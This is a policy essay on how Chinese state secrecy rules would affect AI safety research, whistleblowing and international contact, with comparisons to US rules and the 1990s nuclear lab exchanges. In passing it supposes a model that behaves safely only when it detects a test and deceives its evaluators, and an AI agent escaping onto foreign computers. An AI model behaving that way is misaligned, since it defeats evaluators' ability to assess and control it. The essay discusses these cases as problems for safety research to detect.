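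Microsoft found that Chinese hacking groups were using more previously unknown flaws after the 2021 rules took effect, and called the rules a "likely" cause, though it had less than a year of data. American sanctions had already reduced reports from some Chinese companies before the rules existed, so the rules may not explain all of the decline in warnings to foreign firms. The evidence suggests that the rules moved some warnings out of public view, but it is too limited to measure how much damage this did.

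Cary and Del Rosso found that the ministry must share the reports with the national computer emergency centre, whose partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security. They could not establish what that office does with the reports. Separately, Insurance Journal (2025) reports that employees of the Chinese security firm i-Soon discussed, in leaked files, a request to the police ministry for flaws found at a Chinese hacking contest.

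The system may help defenders as well. If security companies can see the reports, they can write software to detect an attack before a fix is available. But a safety researcher who reported a reliable way round a model's safeguards could not be sure that the state would use it only to fix the model.

### The doctors in Wuhan

In December 2019, several doctors in Wuhan warned others about a new form of pneumonia, and the authorities treated some of these doctors very differently from others. Zhang Jixian, a lung specialist, reported unusual cases to her hospital on 27 December, and the hospital told the local disease control centre. The provincial government later gave her an award.

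Ai Fen, who ran the emergency department at Wuhan Central Hospital, sent a colleague a laboratory report that mentioned a SARS coronavirus. The hospital's disciplinary office reprimanded her. Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at the same hospital, saw the report and on 30 December 2019 warned former classmates in a private chat group. Screenshots spread online. On 1 January, Wuhan police announced that they had dealt with eight people for spreading rumours, and on 3 January they made Li sign a letter admitting to false statements. He caught the virus at work and died on 7 February.

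His death caused such public anger that the National Supervisory Commission, China's top anti-corruption agency, sent investigators to Wuhan that day. In March, they found that the police had been wrong to issue the letter and had not followed proper procedure. The police withdrew it, apologised to his family and disciplined two officers. In April, the government named Li a martyr.

These cases show that officials can punish a correct warning before anyone has checked it, and that how a warning is raised can matter more than what it says. Zhang's experience is the better argument for reporting internally, but her report did not quickly lead to a public warning either. Officials did not confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January, more than three weeks after she raised the alarm.

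Cases like Li's reveal less about classified programmes. Police reprimanded Li for spreading rumours, not for leaking a secret, and the correction came after millions of people had heard about his case. If a secret programme reprimanded a tester, the public would probably never find out. Outsiders can't tell how often that happens, or how often managers listen to concerns.

An episode from the earlier SARS epidemic is closer to version C. According to the political scientist Yanzhong Huang, experts in Guangdong sent a report on the disease to the provincial health bureau in January 2003. The report was marked top secret, and for three days nobody authorized to open it was available. The experts had used the right channel, but the secrecy marking delayed their warning.

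### Whether insiders would be heard

A defender of secrecy could argue that a scientist in a state programme doesn't need the public because she can reach decision-makers. Some history supports this. In March 1986, four senior scientists wrote to Deng Xiaoping urging China to invest in advanced technology. One of them, Wang Ganchang, had worked on China's nuclear weapons under a false name. Deng approved the idea within days, and it became the 863 Programme, which funded Chinese high technology for decades.

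Leaders also consult AI scientists. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University lectured the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group, on AI in April 2025. Experts who are not invited to do this can write internal reports, known as *neican*, which universities, think tanks and state media send to officials. They can say things in these reports that newspapers would not print. A leader may write instructions on a report, and institutions often treat this as an achievement for its author.

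But the 1986 letter asked for a new programme. Documented cases of scientists inside a secret Chinese programme persuading leaders to slow it down are much harder to find, though such cases might exist and still be secret. Even so, superiors respond differently to a scientist who asks for money than to one who warns that the project is failing.

Access to ministers also depends on rank. A tester who finds a fault in a secret AI model might never meet a minister, even if her programme's chief scientist sees one every month. Her internal report on the fault would be a state secret, so she would need approval to send it to anyone outside the group cleared to read it. If the chief scientist thought the fault was minor, the minister might hear only that the model had passed its safety tests.

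Secrecy would therefore silence some people and give others more influence. A well-connected chief scientist could probably do more with one private conversation than with a published paper. An ordinary tester would lose most of her ways to be heard, and leaders would lose the chance to ask an independent group whether she was right. The defence is strongest if leaders seek out bad news, but that depends on their habits, and the secrecy rules do nothing to ensure it.

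### American channels for classified warnings

The United States also punishes people who give secrets to the press, but it gives insiders more ways to complain. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appeals of agency decisions regarding classification challenges*, a person with authorised access who believes in good faith that a classification is improper can challenge it, then appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies. Under a CIA rule reproduced by FindLaw, the challenger has 45 days after a refusal to appeal within the agency. The executive order on classification also forbids officials to classify information to hide a violation of the law or prevent embarrassment. The Chinese rules contain no such ban, and they include damage to the country's reputation among the grounds for classifying scientific work.

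Under an older rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Authority and purpose*, people with access have the right to challenge only as part of their work for the government, and the public does not have this right.

Under a 1998 law, an intelligence employee can also take an "urgent concern" outside her chain of command to an inspector general, an internal watchdog, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. If it does, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to Congress's intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not pass it on, the employee can contact the committees herself, provided she follows the agency's instructions on protecting secrets.

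Officials can obstruct this process. In 2019, an inspector general judged a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine to be urgent and credible, but the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld it from Congress. The committees obtained it after a public dispute, and Trump dismissed the inspector general the following year.

Using the approved channels does not guarantee safety either. Thomas Drake, an official at the US National Security Agency, took concerns about a surveillance programme to his superiors, the Defense Department's inspector general and congressional staff. He later spoke to a journalist, and prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act. In 2011 they dropped those charges, and he pleaded guilty to a minor computer offence. The Act has no public-interest defence. In 2018 a court sentenced Reality Winner, a contractor, to more than five years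 in prison for sending one secret report to a news website.

Like the Beijing researcher, an American in her position could therefore face prison for going to the press. But if the project belonged to an intelligence agency, the American could lawfully take the warning to legislators who do not answer to the agency and may belong to a rival party. In version C, the Beijing researcher could lawfully take hers only to bodies that answer to the Communist Party, and would usually need the project's consent to tell any not already cleared.

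## Keeping contact with foreign colleagues

Chinese rules allow scientists on classified projects to meet foreigners, but limit what they may say and require them to tell their employers first. The harm to safety research therefore depends on how much researchers would have to leave out of a useful conversation. Nuclear weapons scientists from China and the United States, who had far more to hide than most AI researchers, worked together for several years in the 1990s on protecting nuclear material. This is the closest precedent for cooperation on safety between people who keep secrets from each other.

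### The rules for meeting and sharing

Article 29 of the 2015 provisions on secrecy in science and technology requires people with access to scientific secrets to report to their institution's secrecy office before they take part in a scientific exchange with foreigners. The article doesn't require them to apply for permission, but under other rules a talk must pass a confidentiality review and a trip abroad needs exit approval. A researcher who joins by video call from Beijing doesn't need exit approval but must still report the exchange beforehand.

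Article 30 bans secrets from open lectures, study visits and joint research, but does not ban the activities themselves. A safety tester on a secret project could still write a paper about an open model with a colleague at a foreign university. She would have to leave out anything she had learned only from the project, which would be hard if the secret model gave her the idea for the experiment.

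Article 31 forbids people to bring scientific secrets into private contacts and correspondence, or to send them over the internet or by ordinary post. Revealing a secret to an old friend over dinner therefore breaks the rules, just as revealing it in a lecture would.

The lawful way to share a secret abroad is through Article 32, which requires official approval and a confidentiality agreement with the recipient. Who approves depends on the level:

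| Level of the secret | Who must approve sharing it abroad |
|---|---|
| Top secret | Normally nobody may share it; if sharing is truly necessary, the responsible central department must agree and the national science authority must approve |
| Middle level | The responsible central department |
| Lowest level | The responsible central or provincial department |

Article 32 sets no criteria for approval and no deadline for an answer, so it suits a planned agreement between two institutions much better than a quick question between two researchers. The confidentiality agreement also limits the benefit to safety, because a foreign tester who signed one might confirm that a Chinese model was deceiving its evaluators and then be unable to warn other developers.

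Under Article 34, classified projects should not, in principle, employ people from outside mainland China, and an organisation that needs such a person must apply for approval. If a university group took on classified work, a foreign postdoctoral researcher in the group would probably have to stay off that project, even if she knew the test methods best.

Newer rules also reach some unclassified exchanges. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* describes outbound investment rules, in force since July 2026, that restrict sending technical staff abroad, guiding foreigners' technical work and arranging cross-border training when any of these involves technology that China bans from export. Few safety researchers work with such technology now. But if the October draft of the export catalogue takes effect, teaching a foreign team to build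 a highly capable cyberattack agent for testing could be restricted.

Suppose the Beijing researcher meets her foreign colleague at a conference, and he asks whether she has seen a model that behaves safely only when it detects a test. In version A, where anyone can download the model, she can describe her experiment and he can repeat it that evening. In version C, the classified project, she can discuss other people's published papers but cannot tell him that her own model has the fault. If she has been talking freely until then, he may infer the answer from her sudden silence. So a careful researcher might avoid the whole subject, including the parts she could lawfully discuss.

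### Joint papers and conferences

Chinese and American researchers wrote many AI papers together before the latest travel controls. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2023, the number of joint papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, but grew by only about 2 per cent in the final year. WIRED magazine later found that researchers at American and Chinese institutions had worked together on 134 of 4,497 papers (3.0 per cent) at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, in 2024 and 141 of 5,290 (2.7 per cent) in 2025.

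These figures cover AI in general, and they all predate the exit approvals that journalists reported in May 2026, so they cannot show the effect of those approvals. Later counts of joint papers may not show it either, because people can write a paper together without travelling, and a paper published in late 2026 may describe work from the year before.

Conference attendance should respond faster to the controls, but fewer Chinese researchers might also attend because of refused American visas, cost or their own caution. Isolating the effect of the Chinese controls would require comparing researchers on the approval lists with similar researchers who were not on them, and the lists are secret. The controls have very likely stopped some trips, but nobody can yet show that they have changed the overall amount of joint research.

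### Dialogues, reports and testing networks

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring senior Chinese and Western scientists together to agree on statements about extreme risks. The first was held in England in 2023, and others have since been held in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Participants at the March 2024 Beijing meeting proposed several "red lines" that no AI system should cross. One concerned any system that consistently misleads its designers or regulators about its dangerous abilities, which is close to what the hypothetical researcher in Beijing has found.

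The scientists can sign a statement that deceiving evaluators is dangerous without using secret data or saying which models do it. But if all the best evidence came from classified projects, the Chinese participants would have to rely on evidence from older or weaker models, or sign statements without being able to discuss the strongest evidence for them.

Chinese scientists have also contributed to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. China was among the 30 countries that nominated experts to advise on the first edition, published in January 2025. The report summarises available research, so secrecy would affect it indirectly, by leaving less to summarise.

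Testing networks need closer contact because their members compare methods and sometimes test the same model. Governments that had set up AI safety institutes formed an international network in November 2024, but China was not a founding member. Chinese and foreign institutes can still test open models from each other's countries, as the British AI Security Institute did with Kimi K3, but they cannot test classified ones.

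### The US–China dialogue of 2026

Chinese and American officials now also discuss AI directly. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue between their governments. According to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the agreement was likely to end a two-year freeze in direct talks on AI safety.

In September, China's commerce ministry said that China and the US had held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in the US, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Trump and Xi met at the White House later that month, the US announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

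Whether that exchange took place remains unconfirmed. When a reporter asked about the date on 8 October, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman referred them to the responsible department, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News later reported that the two sides had agreed to hold the exchange on 27 November.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed to establish "joint guardrails", but gave no details or timetable, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The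 leaders' conversation may have loosely met the November deadline, but it was not a technical exchange between people who test models.

Bessent had described more practical plans before the trip. In a speech that ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes, he said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release. Test methods are a promising subject because officials can often describe them without revealing how a particular model performed.

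The incident channel is less likely to help with early warnings. It is meant to alert the other government to serious incidents, and a fault found in a laboratory may not count as one. If the model was classified, Chinese officials would also need to approve any disclosure about it. The channel would be more useful after an AI agent escaped onto foreign computers, when both governments would already have a reason to talk.

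The usefulness of the 2026 dialogue between the United States and China also depends on who takes part. When the two countries held AI talks in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The 2026 dialogue began within trade negotiations, so it could run into the same problem. A safety question might become a bargaining point, and a tariff dispute could delay a meeting about testing.

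Former American officials told Chow that safety talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). This is a good argument for American participation, but a Chinese secrecy officer could also use it to keep well-informed researchers away from the talks.

### American limits on exchange

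American restrictions can also prevent a meeting or joint project. Since 2020, a presidential proclamation has barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, which connects civilian research to the armed forces, from entering the United States. When the two governments renewed their science and technology agreement in December 2024, they limited it to basic research, and the American side said it excluded critical and emerging technologies.

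American export controls can also affect Chinese researchers who never travel abroad. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had helped host the Beijing safety dialogue, on its Entity List. American organisations generally need a licence to send controlled technology to institutions on the list. They may still discuss published research with those institutions, but a cautious university lawyer could advise against any joint project.

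On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes an interim rule that limits Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and servers. The rule could hinder a safety project in which a Chinese company runs large tests on a foreign partner's computers. A joint study that used small models would need much less computing power and might not be affected.

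These limits are narrower than wholesale classification, because they leave most published work open to discussion. But they add to the Chinese controls. To attend a meeting in the United States, a researcher needs both permission to leave China and an American visa, and may fail to get either. If the meeting is in Singapore or Europe, the researcher doesn't need an American visa but still needs permission to leave China.

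### The nuclear laboratory exchanges

American and Chinese nuclear weapons scientists began building regular contacts in the early 1990s. Danny Stillman, who ran intelligence work at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, toured Chinese nuclear sites several times from 1990. In 1994, the American laboratories began arranging formal cooperation with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons and was then led by the physicist Hu Side. Nancy Prindle's 1998 article in *The Nonproliferation Review* describes the programme that followed.

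Three American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, played leading roles. Their Chinese partners included the weapons academy and the China Institute of Atomic Energy near Beijing. The two sides worked mainly on protecting nuclear material from theft, verifying compliance with arms control agreements, and controlling nuclear exports. China stopped testing nuclear weapons in July 1996 and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty two months later, so its scientists had a practical interest in how other countries would verify the ban.

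In 1998, the Chinese and American sides demonstrated a system for protecting nuclear material at the China Institute of Atomic Energy. It combined physical security with equipment for measuring and recording the material, so staff could notice if any was missing. A Chinese institute could use these methods without telling the Americans how much plutonium China had or how its warheads worked.

Both governments limited the exchanges to unclassified subjects. Officials from several American agencies reviewed the programme's plans, and the laboratories checked what their staff intended to present. The Chinese scientists needed permission from their superiors, but much less is publicly known about how they got it. These controls made the exchanges slower than ordinary academic cooperation. They also protected the participants, who could show that their governments had approved the subject in advance.

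Cooperation was more limited on technology closer to the weapons themselves. China reportedly also asked for help with permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The Clinton administration refused because it feared the information would reveal too much about American weapon design. Better locks on China's weapons would have made both countries safer, but the administration did not think this justified the disclosure.

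The exchanges collapsed in 1999 because of a political crisis. Los Alamos dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist whom investigators suspected of passing warhead secrets to China. In May, a congressional committee led by Representative Christopher Cox published a report accusing China of stealing American warhead designs and describing scientific visits as an opportunity for Chinese intelligence. The same month, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, killing three people. China suspended arms control talks, and Congress restricted visits to the American laboratories by people from sensitive countries.

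There is little public evidence that the exchange programme caused the losses that alarmed Congress. The best-known alleged theft, of information about the W-88 warhead, predated the programme. Prosecutors never charged Lee with spying for China. In 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling defence information, and they dropped the other 58. This did not save the programme, because its supporters could not easily prove that unclassified meetings had never led to an indiscreet conversation.

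Secrecy also limited what the public could learn from the visits. Stillman wrote a book about the facilities that Chinese scientists had chosen to show him in China, but American officials at first blocked it and later cleared only part of the text.

Cooperation on nuclear security later resumed under tighter government control. The two countries held another demonstration near Beijing in 2005, and a nuclear security training centre supported by both opened in the city in 2016. The original exchanges therefore had some lasting effect, but practical work on a comparable scale took about six years to resume.

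### What the precedent means for AI

Scientists who do classified work can cooperate on safety when they can discuss the safety problem without revealing secrets. A guard, for example, can protect plutonium without knowing the design of the warhead. AI researchers might similarly be able to discuss how to protect model weights from theft, keep reliable logs of what agents do, and decide whom to call when an agent attacks a foreign network, without describing how a secret model works.

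Research on whether a model deceives its testers is harder to separate from information about the model itself. The Beijing researcher's result describes how the model behaves, and her foreign colleague needs the prompts and answers to check it. Sharing her work is therefore more like sharing information about the locks on nuclear weapons than about how to store plutonium.

AI researchers can download capable open models and use them in real joint experiments with foreign colleagues, whereas the weapons scientists could not share a working warhead. But they also face an obstacle that the weapons scientists did not, because companies compete commercially over the same methods that make their models safe. A government that was relaxed about military secrets might still refuse to help a foreign competitor.

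### How contact could change

If China classified a frontier AI programme, contact with foreign colleagues would probably continue through people outside it. University theorists, retired officials and researchers who work on open models could still attend conferences and write papers. They could share test methods, general theory and results that anyone can repeat. Their meetings could also prevent misunderstandings about what terms mean. The American National Academies and a Chinese group of arms control scientists have held unofficial talks since 1988, and in 2008 they published a glossary of about 1,000 nuclear security terms in English and Chinese.

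Outsiders can also keep talking when officials disagree. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025) reports that American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue in October 2025 agreed that AI creates systemic risks that no country can address alone. But people outside a classified programme cannot say what its newest model does, and insiders cannot legally tell them.

Contact could instead become official and scripted. Government representatives could warn of an incident with an authority that no academic has, and they could share classified details under Article 32 if the right department approved. Another government would also find it easier to act on an official warning than on a conference rumour.

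Official dialogue would be less candid. An official delegate may have to repeat an agreed position, and may not know enough to answer a technical question. A tester's finding would have to pass through her managers, the programme's secrecy office and at least one ministry before it reached a foreign expert, and any of them could remove the detail the expert needed. The 1990s exchanges avoided much of this because the delegations included scientists who did the work themselves. Chinese and American officials could do the same by bringing people who test models to the dialogue and agreeing beforehand on an open model for them to examine.

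Contact could also stop. Scientists would still read each other's published papers and test the models companies released, but they could no longer ask each other why an experiment had failed or privately warn that a published result looked wrong. Each side might wrongly conclude from the other's silence that the other was making progress towards a dangerous system, or was confident that its own system was safe. Personal trust would take time to rebuild even after political relations improved.

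The secrecy rules could lead to a breakdown in contact, although they don't require one. In 1999, contact broke down when accusations of spying made it politically risky for officials to defend the meetings. A similar accusation against an AI researcher could have the same effect, even if nobody proved that she had disclosed a secret.
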